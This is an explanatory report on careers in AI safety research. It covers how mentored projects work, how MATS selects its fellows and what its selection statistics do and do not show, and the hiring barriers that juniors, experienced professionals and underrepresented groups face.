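Mentors can provide much of their value before the work starts, by choosing a question of the right size. A beginner with 25 hours can't settle whether language models deceive people, but may be able to repeat one published deception test on a newer model. SPAR asks mentors to design projects that fit into three months of part-time work. BlueDot's experts help participants narrow down their own ideas, and BlueDot says its mentoring is for this, "not teaching you to code".

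Once the work is under way, a mentor can catch errors while they are easy to fix. Suppose a team tests a model on questions that were in its training data. A mentor who has made this mistake before may spot it in the second week, after the team has lost a few evenings, whereas a team that discovers it at the final presentation has lost the whole project.

Newcomers also have to learn how to judge a result. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* lists noticing "contradictions and missing parts" as a basic research skill. This is hard to learn from published papers because they usually leave out false starts, but a newcomer can learn it by watching a mentor doubt an exciting graph and ask for one more comparison.

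Finally, a mentor can write a reference. After three months, they know how someone reacts when an experiment fails, which a finished paper does not show. Some mentors also invite people back for another project or hire them. These contacts seem to help at the next stage, though the evidence is thin. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 218 former MATS fellows, found 13 people who had moved directly between SPAR and MATS and nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS.

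Peers can do some of a mentor's work, such as explaining readings, finding bugs, commenting on drafts and keeping each other to deadlines. In *Launching the Technical AI Safety Club*, BlueDot Impact invites current and former participants to a video call that is always open, where they can discuss problems they are stuck on. But beginners may all miss the same flaw in an experiment, and a reference from a fellow beginner carries little weight.

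AI tools can take over more of the technical help, such as debugging code or explaining a difficult paper as many times as someone asks. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists a post called "Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project". To vibe-code is to describe a program in ordinary language and let an AI write it. One team leader at AI Safety Camp also encourages AI coding tools but insists on "robust and tested solutions".

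An AI tool can also suggest questions and criticise a research plan, but the newcomer has to decide whether the criticism is right, which is difficult without the judgement they are trying to learn. Coding agents may make a mentor's judgement more important, because they let a team run more experiments and someone has to interpret the results. A mentor can also vouch for a newcomer to an employer, which a chatbot can't do.

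### When mentors mattered less than expected

*Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* describes the camp's mentoring as "surprisingly" low in value to participants. An independent researcher who interviewed participants and mentors wrote it during the camp's sixth edition.

At that time, teams chose their own topics and worked for about a hundred hours. Most mentors spent little time on the projects, so the teams made nearly all the decisions. The interviewer compares the typical mentor to an occasional voice of conscience who also proofread the final report. The mentors' help was useful, but the teams could have managed without it.

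Participants often valued what they learned about themselves. Before the interviews, the researcher guessed that about 35% of the camp's value came from letting people show their ability, 25% from the research and 15% from learning. Afterwards, the researcher attributed 35% to finding out whether the work suited people, 30% to showing ability and only 15% to the research. These percentages are one person's impressions. The camp's coordinator, also giving a personal impression, agreed with them for the first five editions and added that contacts had mattered a great deal for some careers.

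The interviews don't show that beginners can do without mentors, because the participants had typically spent one to three years thinking about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), and many were already good at machine learning. They needed a reason to start and a group to work with more than they needed teaching. The mentors were also often a poor match. According to the coordinator, the camp found a fitting mentor for "at most a few teams" in the later of those editions, and most teams just received a list of willing mentors after choosing a topic.

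The interviewer also gave reasons not to add more supervision. A good result impresses an employer less if a mentor made the important decisions. A mentor and a team might also produce more research by working separately on different topics than by working together.

AI Safety Camp had already changed its format by the time the interviewer wrote. For the sixth edition, mentors picked the research problems and newcomers applied to work on them. In the early results, about three mentors were slightly negative about the experience and three were positive, and at least half the teams explored something other than what their mentor had planned.

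The camp now requires whoever proposes a project to spend at least ten hours a week on it, the same minimum as the rest of the team, so a leader can no longer just proofread the final report. In return, it accepts less senior leaders, who can be only a year into a PhD. SPAR asks for more experience but accepts as little as two hours a week. A complete beginner may do better with a leader who has more time, while someone who can already run experiments may gain more from a few hours with a senior researcher.

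### What newcomers learn to work on

Mentors who propose projects also decide which topics newcomers learn. In December 2026, Garg studied this by labelling the research themes of the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and another fellowship, Pivotal, had listed publicly. Garg's account of the findings begins with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular parts of its network.

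Garg describes a fellowship project as "more like a bet than a menu", because a mentor with limited time offers the question that seems most worth three months of a newcomer's work. Together, the lists of projects show which kinds of research current mentors expect to matter.

This is a useful way to look at the field, but it measures the supply of mentors as well as the importance of topics. A subject with many experienced researchers can have many projects, which train people who can later mentor others in it, so an early lead can last even if other problems become more urgent. Some topics are also more practical for beginners. They can study the inside of a small public model at home, while a project on how an AI company monitors its own agents may require access that no outsider has.

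A count of listed projects also doesn't measure how many people learn each topic, because one project may have a single newcomer and another six, and some mentors take nobody. SPAR listed five times as many projects as AI Safety Camp in early 2026, so it would dominate a simple total. The programmes also have very different purposes. SPAR's list included two Berkeley researchers' plan to detect signs of deception inside a model, and work on how to regulate companies that make synthetic DNA. AI Safety Camp gave much more space to campaigns and policies for stopping or slowing AI development.

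An applicant's choice of programme therefore partly determines what they will be qualified to do afterwards. Someone who wants to work on a rare topic may find only one suitable mentor, or none, so they might consider leading a project at AI Safety Camp once they have some research experience.

### Absent mentors, unpaid hours and unread reports

BlueDot can find another facilitator if one leaves halfway through a course. A mentored project is harder to continue if the mentor leaves, because it often depends on the interests and knowledge of the person who proposed it. One SPAR participant thanked a mentor for remaining available "even as he started a new key role". A less committed mentor might have stopped replying, and nobody seems to have published figures on how often that happens.

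SPAR's written reports should help its staff notice when a project has stalled. Working in a team also helps. If a mentor is absent, three people can keep each other going for a few weeks, while someone working alone may stop. But the underlying problem is a shortage of senior researchers with time to guide newcomers. SPAR grew from 80 projects to 137 in one round, and finding that many mentors probably means accepting some who have rarely supervised anyone. Kairos is hiring research managers to support its newer and less experienced mentors. This should make the programme more reliable, but it also raises the cost.

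Unpaid work is a problem even when the mentoring is good. SPAR says its flexible hours make it accessible to people balancing school or a job, and five hours a week may well be manageable. But AI Safety Camp requires ten hours a week for 14 weeks, which adds up to three and a half full-time weeks, and a MATS fellow would receive nearly $4,400 for the same amount of time.

Both programmes can pay some costs, but seldom living costs such as rent. A SPAR team can spend thousands of dollars on computing while its members earn nothing. When AI Safety Camp invited leaders for its 2026 edition, it had no money for stipends and said that if it received a grant, it could pay only participants living in low-income countries. In a separate appeal, it set aside matched donations for such stipends and for reimbursing teams. A small stipend buys more in those countries, but the policy does not help poor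 applicants in cities such as London or Chicago.

Other projects are finished but have little effect because nobody reads the result. The programmes try to find an audience for this work. BlueDot Impact features the best sprint projects on its website, and participants at its *Technical AI Safety Demo Day* give two- or three-minute talks before discussing their work in small groups. SPAR invites researchers from organisations such as METR and Redwood Research to its own Demo Day. But with 137 projects in a round, a visitor would need more than eleven hours to spend five minutes on each.

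Projects that mentors propose have an advantage here because at least one researcher already wanted to know the answer. Newcomers who choose their own question can get some of the same benefit by first asking who would use the result. A small fix to a tool like TransformerLens may be a better first project than an ambitious report, since the tool's users benefit from the fix even if they never read about it.

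## How paid fellowships choose among applicants

People who finish a mentored project often apply next for a full-time paid fellowship. More is publicly known about selection at MATS than at any comparable programme.

### What MATS offers

For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend for twelve weeks and $12,000 for computing. It also offered housing, meals, travel, a mentor, and a research manager to help keep the project on track. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS raised the stipend by about 18%, to $6,400 a month. Fellows on technical tracks can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, more than a summer fellow had for the whole programme.

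Fellows normally work 40 hours a week and meet their mentor for at least one hour a week, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. About three-quarters then stay for the funded extension, which can last a year. MATS tells applicants that the extension depends on their mentor's support and on reviewers who read their work without knowing whose it is (MATS, 2026). A successful application can lead to up to 15 months of paid research.

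### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

The most detailed account of how MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a collection of 31 short analyses dated 10 May. It is unsigned and not on MATS's website, and MATS does not appear to have published the results elsewhere. It is probably an internal working document, since it uses applicants' records and mentors' ratings and recommends changes to the next round. Its technical notes mention a file of instructions for Claude, so an AI agent may have done much of the work.

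It also contains mistakes. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, one of its pages, says that the share of applicants with doctorates shrank modestly. The table on the same page shows a rise from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then a sudden fall to 8%, which probably reflects a gap in the data. The basic counts look more reliable. The figures below come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

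| Summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the automated screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentor stage | 804 | 36% |
| Got a test, an interview or a ranking from mentors | 519 | 24% |
| Got a ranking from mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants first filled in a form, which took most of them one or two hours. A language model removed those who clearly fell short, then scored the rest. On the empirical track, for people who want to run experiments, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Within technical skills, machine-learning engineering counted for more than other programming or mathematics.

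Research experience earned full credit only if it was directly relevant to the projects the applicant wanted. Experience in a neighbouring field earned 85% of the credit, and experience in a distant one 60%. An applicant who scores three out of four on everything gets a total of 3.0 if their research is directly relevant. If the applicant is a physicist and the model classifies physics as distant, the total drops to 2.4, just below the average for people who reached the mentor stage. Applicants from other fields can still score well, but they need stronger records than insiders to get the same total.

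About 600 people reached the mentor stage on their scores. MATS also advanced some who had scored below the cut-off, which helps explain the total of 804. Applicants at this stage chose "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors read the applications, tested or interviewed some people, and ranked those they were willing to take. MATS made offers to 126 of the 189 and waitlisted the other 63.

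MATS uses a language model to grade applications but forbids applicants from using one to write them, unless a particular form or test allows it. The analysis found that mentors seemed to mark down applications that detection software flagged as AI-written, and it recommended a clearer policy.

The process takes much longer for people who get past the first form. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a fellow's account of spending 35 to 40 hours on the autumn 2026 round, including 20 to 25 hours on about 4,500 words of answers for nine streams. Eight of the nine streams rejected the applicant, who scored 435 out of 600 on a coding test, apparently one of the lower results, but got a place after a strong essay and a 25-minute interview. The applicant was new to the field but had three research papers, one with a well-known mathematician, and an internship at a well-known technology company.

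### Whether the best researchers get in

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but this figure can't show whether it chose the right people, because the applicants it rejected might have done just as well. The analysis tests this more directly by comparing what MATS knew about fellows when they applied with how their mentors rated them during the programme.

*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* looks at a commercial coding test that MATS used for the three cohorts before summer 2026. The test predicted fairly well who got in. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected applicant, the accepted applicant had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

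Among fellows, however, the test scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. In the three cohorts, each with only 57 to 71 fellows who had both measures, the correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. A correlation of 1 is a perfect positive relationship, 0 is no consistent relationship, and −1 is a perfect negative one. The combined correlation is about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so a strong positive relationship among the fellows is unlikely.

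The rest of the application predicted mentors' ratings slightly better. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines education, test scores and self-reported skills, and adds reviewers' scores for the two later cohorts. These explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in the ratings, in cohorts of 57, 67 and 55 fellows. The page's summary gives the share as "<25%", but two of the three figures are higher.

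"Variance explained" measures how much better a prediction is than guessing the average. Suppose mentors rate fellows out of ten, and someone guesses that every fellow will get the average rating. They square each error and add up the squares, then guess again using the application data. If the new total is 34% smaller, the data explain 34% of the variance. This percentage overstates how much the typical error shrinks, because the errors are squared. If the typical error was one point at first, it would still be about 0.8 points with 34% explained, and 0.96 points with 8% explained.

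Even these figures are probably too high. The formulas for the two later cohorts used at least seven pieces of information, and with only 67 people, seven irrelevant pieces would appear to explain about a tenth of the variance by chance. The analysis reports no correction for this.

Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of good research. Mentors scored fellows on their skill in their subject, how well they carried out research, their knowledge of AI safety and their commitment to its aims. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores. This may be a halo effect, where a mentor who likes a fellow gives high marks for everything, but good researchers may also be good at all four. Some mentors are probably stricter than others, which no application form can predict. So some of the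 unexplained variation comes from the ratings themselves and doesn't mean MATS overlooked talent.

Publications are a less subjective measure. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, formulas based on application data ranked a fellow who later published above one who didn't in 72% to 78% of pairs. But the analysis tested each formula on the same small group used to build it, which inflates the results. In the two most recent cohorts, the best predictor was earlier publications, so the formulas may mostly reflect that people who have published tend to publish again.

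MATS has changed how it selects fellows, with no obvious effect on the ratings mentors give them. The average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten for four cohorts, according to *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, even though MATS added a central review for the last of them. But mentors may judge fellows against what they have come to expect, so a better cohort could receive the same ratings as a weaker one.

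### How a useful test can look useless

A more basic problem with these studies is that mentors rate only the people who got in. A test may be good at separating strong applicants from weak ones and still show little relation to mentors' ratings, because the weak applicants have already been rejected, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose ten people take a test, and we somehow know what rating each would get if a fellowship admitted all of them:

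| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The test predicts ratings very well, with a correlation of 0.93. If the fellowship admits only the four people with the highest scores, their ratings are 8, 7, 7 and 8, and the correlation among them is zero. Someone who saw only these four might tell the fellowship to drop the test, although it had kept out six people who would have done worse.

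Real selection adds another distortion because programs admit people for different reasons. An applicant with a low coding score needs a strong essay, research record or interview to get in, as the autumn 2026 fellow had, while someone with a top score can get in with weaker ones. If these other strengths matter for research, the low scorers who get in may do as well as the high scorers or better. Among fellows, the correlation between coding scores and research performance can then be slightly negative, as it was in two of the MATS cohorts, even if the test is useful for the whole pool.

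*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that MATS's combined score for summer 2026 put a ranked applicant above an unranked one in 82% of pairs across the empirical track, but in only 68% of pairs at the mentor stage. The first figure is inflated because applicants below the cut-off had little chance of being ranked, however good they were. The second probably understates how well the score works across the whole pool, because applicants at the mentor stage had a narrower range of scores.

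The one outside check on MATS's score has the same problem, because it covers only applicants who had already passed several rounds of selection. A group of mentors that includes researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI set a five-hour test of research engineering, and 87 of these applicants finished it. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between their test results and MATS's score, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26.

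The best way to test a cut-off is to admit some applicants who scored below it. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that MATS partly did this in summer 2026. It added 118 people to the mentor stage despite their low scores, and mentors ranked about 13 of them (11%). That is lower than the 19% for all empirical applicants at that stage, but the cut-off alone would have excluded these 13 or so people.

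MATS also let in 14 people because they did very well on the coding test. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had qualified in the normal way. The sample is small, and a ranking shows only that mentors wanted someone. Still, this result is a reason to be careful about the analysis's advice to drop or play down the coding test, because that advice relies on ratings of people who had already passed selection. MATS kept a coding test in autumn 2026, but changed it to one in which applicants wrote checks on a language model's output.

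### Credentials, references and second attempts

No single item in an application strongly predicted mentors' ratings in all three cohorts. This doesn't show that degrees and papers don't matter, because range restriction applies to them too. Fellows who got in without a degree or a paper presumably had other strengths, so the results can't show how a random applicant without either would have done. The analysis also used level of education, not where people studied, so it can't show whether attending a famous university predicts good research.

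The evidence shows that among people good enough for MATS, small differences on paper do little to predict which ones mentors will rate highly. A fellowship would therefore have little evidence for choosing one strong applicant over another because of one extra publication.

References matter a good deal in selection. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Some of the gap must come from differences between the applicants, since people with such referees have usually worked in the field already. Even so, the weight given to references favours people who have done a mentored project with a well-placed researcher.

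It is unclear whether these references identify better researchers. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* finds that, in the cohort before summer 2026, fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation received ratings 0.33 points higher than other fellows, while those with a referee from academic machine learning received ratings 0.49 points lower. But the analysis covered only 86 fellows, and once it accounted for reviewers' scores, having a referee from the field did not improve the prediction.

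Returning applicants also do better than new ones. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 15.2% of returning applicants got a ranking, compared with 6.2% of new ones. The gap remained among empirical applicants at the mentor stage, at 25.9% and 14.6%. Returning applicants may have improved or learned to write better applications, or the weaker ones may have given up. In any case, people who can afford to keep trying have better odds, which is another way money can matter even when a programme is free and pays its participants.

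### The case for strict selection

Supporters of strict selection first argue that mentors have little time. Meeting a fellow for an hour a week takes at least 12 hours over a summer, not counting time spent reading drafts and answering messages. A fellow who needs constant help leaves the mentor less time for other fellows and for their own research. In late 2025, hiring managers and research leaders told MATS that a senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality of supervision drops.

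A shortage of willing mentors is only part of the explanation. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS had planned for 80 fellows, but the 87 prospective mentors who applied wanted about 223 in total. Twelve outside advisers rated the mentors out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least seven and took some with lower scores to cover more kinds of research. The cohort had 77 fellows. MATS could have found mentors for many more, but it would have needed more money and staff, and its advisers had given some of the additional mentors lower ratings.

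Supporters also argue that a few people will produce most of a fellowship's value, in line with the heavy-tailed view of talent that 80,000 Hours describes. MATS says its alumni helped found more than 30 organisations and research teams, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. If one applicant would go on to start an organisation like that, a fellowship would lose more by rejecting that person than it would gain by admitting several average researchers.

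This argument depends on being able to recognise such people early. In an appendix to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), an anonymous senior researcher scored 60 junior people they had met before 2021 on how promising each had seemed then and how promising they seemed now. The average score barely changed, so the researcher had not been too optimistic or pessimistic overall. But individual scores typically moved by more than a point out of ten, and the two people who now looked best had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". This evidence is only suggestive, because the researcher reconstructed the early scores from memory. A single meeting also reveals less than MATS's tests and essays do.

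A more modest defence of selection is that it screens out the weakest applicants well enough. The analysis argues that an application can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that "fine-grained ranking within the top quintile is largely guesswork". Its evidence supports the second claim better than the first, because MATS has no ratings for people it rejected. Still, an applicant who can't program will probably struggle in twelve weeks of experiments, and few critics of strict selection want a fellowship to admit everybody.

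### The case for wider or partly random admission

The simplest alternative is to admit more people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that many also leave places empty. It argues that they risk losing promising candidates for quite random reasons, because even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well. Filling the empty places would be an easy first step if mentors are willing and the next applicants are nearly as good.

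The 63 people on the MATS waiting list in summer 2026 were the obvious candidates for any extra places. At least one group of mentors had ranked each of them, so a specialist had already judged them worth considering. But admitting them all would have increased the cohort by half, and some of their preferred mentors had no more room.

A fellowship that can't add places could choose partly by lottery. It would admit the clearly strongest applicants, reject those who are clearly not ready, and draw lots among people it can't reliably tell apart. In summer 2026, for example, MATS could have made 90 offers in the usual way, then drawn the other 36 by lot from the remaining 99 people whom mentors had ranked, giving each a 36% chance.

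A lottery like this would stop small advantages, such as one more paper or a better-known referee, from deciding the last places. It could also save applicants time, because a fellowship that didn't try to rank near-equal applicants precisely could ask for shorter essays. The autumn 2026 fellow thinks a typical applicant needs about 18 hours for the form, tests and essays. If all 804 people at the mentor stage in summer took that long, they spent about 14,500 hours in total, or seven years of full-time work, competing for 126 places.

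Mentors are the main obstacle to a lottery. They volunteer their time, and many would object to supervising someone they hadn't chosen. In the analysis, groups that study the inside of models gave more weight to mathematics and research skills, while groups that work on controlling AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills. A single draw across all 99 people would ignore these differences, so MATS would have to hold a separate draw for each group, using only people its mentors had already agreed to accept. Employers might also see a fellowship as a weaker recommendation if it filled some places by lottery, although chance already plays a part in selection.

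Yale EA, a student group, went further and one autumn admitted everyone it interviewed for its fellowship. Over the previous two years, it had found no evidence that interview scores predicted how involved fellows later became, and the interviews took a lot of time and left room for unconscious bias. Like MATS, though, it had measured only people it admitted, which weakened its evidence. A student group can also expand much more cheaply than a fellowship that pays for housing and computing.

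Fellowships can do more for the people they narrowly reject without changing whom they admit. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares rejection letters from about 20 organisations and finds that many send the same letter to everyone, however close they came. MATS varies its letters by stage, and one person who reached the third stage received long, personal comments on their work test, many of them written by a language model. ML4Good, which runs introductory bootcamps, has seven versions of its letter and keeps a waiting list for people who narrowly missed out. The post also proposes that fellowships refer such applicants directly to one another. This would spare some of them another 20-hour application, but the second fellowship would have to trust the first one's judgement.

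## Why juniors and outsiders struggle to get hired

A fellowship lasts a few months, and then the fellow needs a job. Employers complain that they can't find the people they need, even though applicants report competing with hundreds of others for the same post. Both can be right, because most employers want someone who can already work with little help, and few applicants know anyone who could vouch that they do.

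### How a shortage of supervisors keeps juniors out

The fullest account of employers' reasoning is a 2026 report by MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship. For the report, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They came from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and elsewhere.

Their explanation starts with the small number of senior researchers. Each can guide only a few juniors well, and an organisation that grows too quickly overloads its senior staff. Suppose a non-profit has two senior researchers who can each guide three juniors, and a grant that would pay for ten new staff. It can hire six juniors. To use the rest of the money, it advertises for people who need little guidance, and a seventh junior has no chance, however promising.

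Employers look for people who can set their own research agenda and contribute at once, which usually means people with years of experience. MATS Research calls this "hyper-selectivity". It prolongs the shortage of senior researchers, because juniors become senior partly by working under someone senior, and those who never get the chance can't supervise the next group.

An employer with no time to train people would also struggle to cope with a bad hire. The interviewees therefore gave most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves, or to a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

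Fellowships give candidates a mentor who can vouch for them, but some employers said three months was often too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials used only for hiring, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many candidates.

Even with a good reference, fellows have little chance at jobs building safety measures into AI companies' products. The companies separate this work from safety research, and a change that makes a model less harmful must not make it worse at coding or following instructions. They mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ, and nobody can practise the work outside such a company. A few large organisations could have supervised more people, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring.

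These findings come from 23 conversations at organisations that MATS Research picked, and few of the conversations were about policy jobs. The report describes itself as a synthesis of impressions and rarely says how many interviewees held a given view. MATS also has an interest in concluding that fellowships are essential to hiring. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked.

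Even a large unmet need for AI auditors creates few openings for beginners, also because an auditor has to question a company's own researchers and understand the answers. Several American lawmakers want independent auditors to check AI companies' safety practices. A Massachusetts bill, still before the legislature in November 2026, would require yearly compliance audits and separate evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. But "the AI universe is a very small one", the law professor Kevin Frazier told Irwin (2026). *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* reports that too few people have the skills to do these audits and that training more may take longer than many expect.

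### Experienced applicants have trouble too

A set of 25 interviews from 2026 suggests that many people with long careers in other fields also struggle to get hired, even though they know how to work without the supervision that employers may lack. The interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience in fields such as law, government, technology and health care. Thirteen called the move the most complicated career change they had made, and at least three had left secure, well-paid jobs to attempt it.

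One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. People in the field report spending from 30 seconds to about five minutes on each application, so a first reading of all 670 would take roughly six to 56 hours. A reader who spends 30 seconds on an application has little time to work out what an unfamiliar job title meant in another industry.

A hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in a typical round looked ready to move forward immediately. If the employer has one job, it must turn away at least 19 of them, even with a perfect selection process. A reader of *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* made the same point and put the usual number of applicants at 300 to 500 per post. Some capable people give up because they eventually need a job.

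The hiring process can also be long. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews with the organisation's leaders, and a work trial. Another reached the final interview after weeks of tests and found that the interviewer didn't know their earlier work. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. This is hard to reconcile with the common belief in the field that there may be only a few years left to make advanced AI safe, since leaving a post empty also loses months of work.

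Several applicants thought employers were screening for familiarity with the AI safety community, and five people on the hiring side described doing so. They asked which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had joined and whether they knew the usual vocabulary. People mostly gain this familiarity by spending time in the community, so a lawyer with 20 years of experience may do worse on these questions than a student who has been to a few conferences. Nine applicants said they didn't know what employers were looking for.

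*Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* similarly tells applicants who have the right skills but keep failing in later rounds that they may not yet understand AI safety and fit its culture, or may not be showing that they do. In a comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Karen Maria Alston described the persistence needed "simply to reach the starting line".

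How much this screening matters depends on how quickly an outsider can learn the field. In eight earlier interviews with AI safety organisations, several people estimated that a competent senior professional needs only weeks to learn enough for most jobs outside research. If that estimate is right, employers who test for familiarity with the field first are rejecting people for lacking knowledge they could gain in weeks, while professional judgement and contacts take years to build.

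Employers may also misjudge what outsiders bring. The people MATS Research interviewed named direct government experience and policy knowledge as the main gap among candidates for policy work. Yet one applicant with more than 20 years in public health, much of it in government, said several people in AI safety had told them that former officials were too rigid and rule-bound to be a good fit.

The sample of 18 is small and probably leans toward unhappy applicants. Most of them got in touch after the interviewers published an earlier article on hiring problems, and someone who found a job easily had less reason to reply. The interviewers did not separate people who had already succeeded from those still looking. The interviewees' accounts show that eight-month hiring processes and insider questions exist, but not how common they are.

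### Why employers trust people they know

Checking a stranger takes work. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told the AI news publication Transformer that with someone familiar "it's just so much easier". The article, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, treats speed as a real advantage in a field where the technology changes every few months.

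AI-written applications have made strangers even harder to assess. Recruiters in the 2026 interviews described CVs that matched the job advertisement too closely to be true, and applicants who could not discuss the experience they had listed. A colleague who has worked with an applicant for three months can resolve a recruiter's doubts in a short call.

Employers also have a reason to ask whether applicants share their aims. Much safety research is open-ended, and a manager with little time must rely on staff to choose work that would reduce the danger. A skilled researcher who mainly wants publications may choose problems that are easy to publish on. This justifies asking what an applicant thinks could go wrong with AI and what they would do about it, but not whether they have attended certain conferences.

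References are also less informative than employers' trust in them suggests. Among fellows MATS had already selected, having a referee from the field did not improve predictions of mentors' ratings once reviewers' scores were included. Impressive backgrounds can also mislead. One organisation found that several candidates with strong operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well because they prioritised sensibly and used their own judgement.

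Hiring acquaintances can also harm the research. Some academics who study language complained to Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the conferences where researchers published them. Someone from that academic community would know the earlier work but might not know anyone at the organisation that needs it.

MATS Research reports a suggestion that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering independence, speed, communication and choice of research questions. This could keep the useful part of a reference while opening it to more people, because employers could compare fellows even if they had never met the mentor. It would only help people who already had a mentor, though, and mentors who know that their fellows' careers depend on the evaluation may exaggerate their praise,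 as some professors do for their students.

### Who loses out

Critics say that these habits keep particular groups out. The evidence is much better for some of the claims than for others.

Getting hired is hardest for people who live far from a few cities. Employers and fellowships state where people must be, and Transformer describes a field clustered in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often share offices, homes and friends. Some employers hold work tests that last several days and require candidates to attend in person, so an applicant may need a visa, a flight and time off before they know whether they will get an offer. Nobody in these accounts counts how many people drop out because of these requirements, but organisations could remove some of them right away.

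An open letter to the effective altruism community argues that AI safety also shuts out Black researchers, even if no one is prejudiced. It says funding depends on introductions from people in a few universities and social circles. Fellowships ask for a track record in a field that has made little effort to recruit at historically Black colleges and universities, which were founded to educate Black students when most other American colleges excluded them. Employers also look for "culture fit", which, according to the letter, means being familiar with certain online discussions.

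Each step resembles something employers describe in the two sets of interviews. But the letter contains no figures on how many Black researchers apply or get in. Its author asks readers to look at the last ten fellowship cohorts and see who is missing. That would be a start, but a count of fellows alone would not show whether few Black researchers apply or many apply and few get in. Programmes need to recruit more widely in the first case and look at how they select in the second. Fellowships would have to publish figures for each stage to show which is happening.

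In *The Cost of a Closed Loop*, a product designer who works on AI and animal welfare writes under a pseudonym that one AI safety organisation rejected the designer three times in nine months, presented the designer's product in material for funders, and then asked the designer to help as an unpaid graphic designer. Two of the 12 fellows the organisation listed for one of its programmes were women, as were two of the 31 technical staff at a second organisation, which had rejected the designer for a job without an interview.

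*The Cost of a Closed Loop* compares these figures with a survey in which 71% of effective altruists were men. If both organisations had picked people at random from a group that was 29% women, the one with 12 fellows would have two or fewer women about 28% of the time, so we can conclude very little from that count. The one with 31 people would have two or fewer only about 0.2% of the time. But applicants for technical jobs may include a smaller share of women than the effective altruism community does, and the designer looked up these two organisations after being rejected by both. The second count is a good reason to ask that organisation for its applicant figures, but it doesn't show what happens across the field.

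The same essay argues that referrals make the gender imbalance worse because three out of four people refer candidates of their own gender. Taken literally, that figure implies the reverse. In a group that is 70% male, out of every 100 referrals, men would refer 52.5 men and women would refer 7.5, so 60% of those referred would be male, a more balanced mix than the group itself. For referrals to preserve or increase the imbalance, men would have to favour men more strongly than women favour women. This could easily happen if most of the people everyone knows in the field are men, but the essay gives no evidence that it does.

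For social scientists, the best evidence concerns research methods. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). They asked how useful it was to study people directly, through interviews or experiments for instance, compared with methods such as automated tests of a model. Technical researchers showed a smaller preference for studying people than those who work on technology and society, and collaborated less often with other disciplines.

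This could put a psychologist or anthropologist at a disadvantage if technical researchers do the hiring. But Bo and colleagues did not study hiring, and their estimates imply that technical researchers still preferred studies with people for serious, current risks. Respondents who were asked what stopped them from doing such studies rated lack of time at 2.6 on a scale from zero to four and effects on their career at only 0.93. Cost can also be an obstacle. One interviewee had to drop a study estimated to cost $300,000, while another said that a computational paper might cost less than $1,000.

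In a follow-up interview, one woman in a theoretical research group said she avoided studies with human subjects because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as women's research. People who agreed to these interviews probably cared more than average about this kind of work, so her experience may not be typical. But it shows how a low opinion of a method can discourage someone from entering a subject long before they apply for a job.

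### Programmes built for researchers

In 2025, a former participant in Non-Trivial, a highly selective fellowship for people not yet at university, argued that the field trains people for the wrong jobs. Most people in AI safety agree that research is not the career with the greatest shortage of people, yet almost all the entry programmes are for researchers. The participant had expected the next step after Non-Trivial to be fairly easy, but spent six months applying to fellowships without success.

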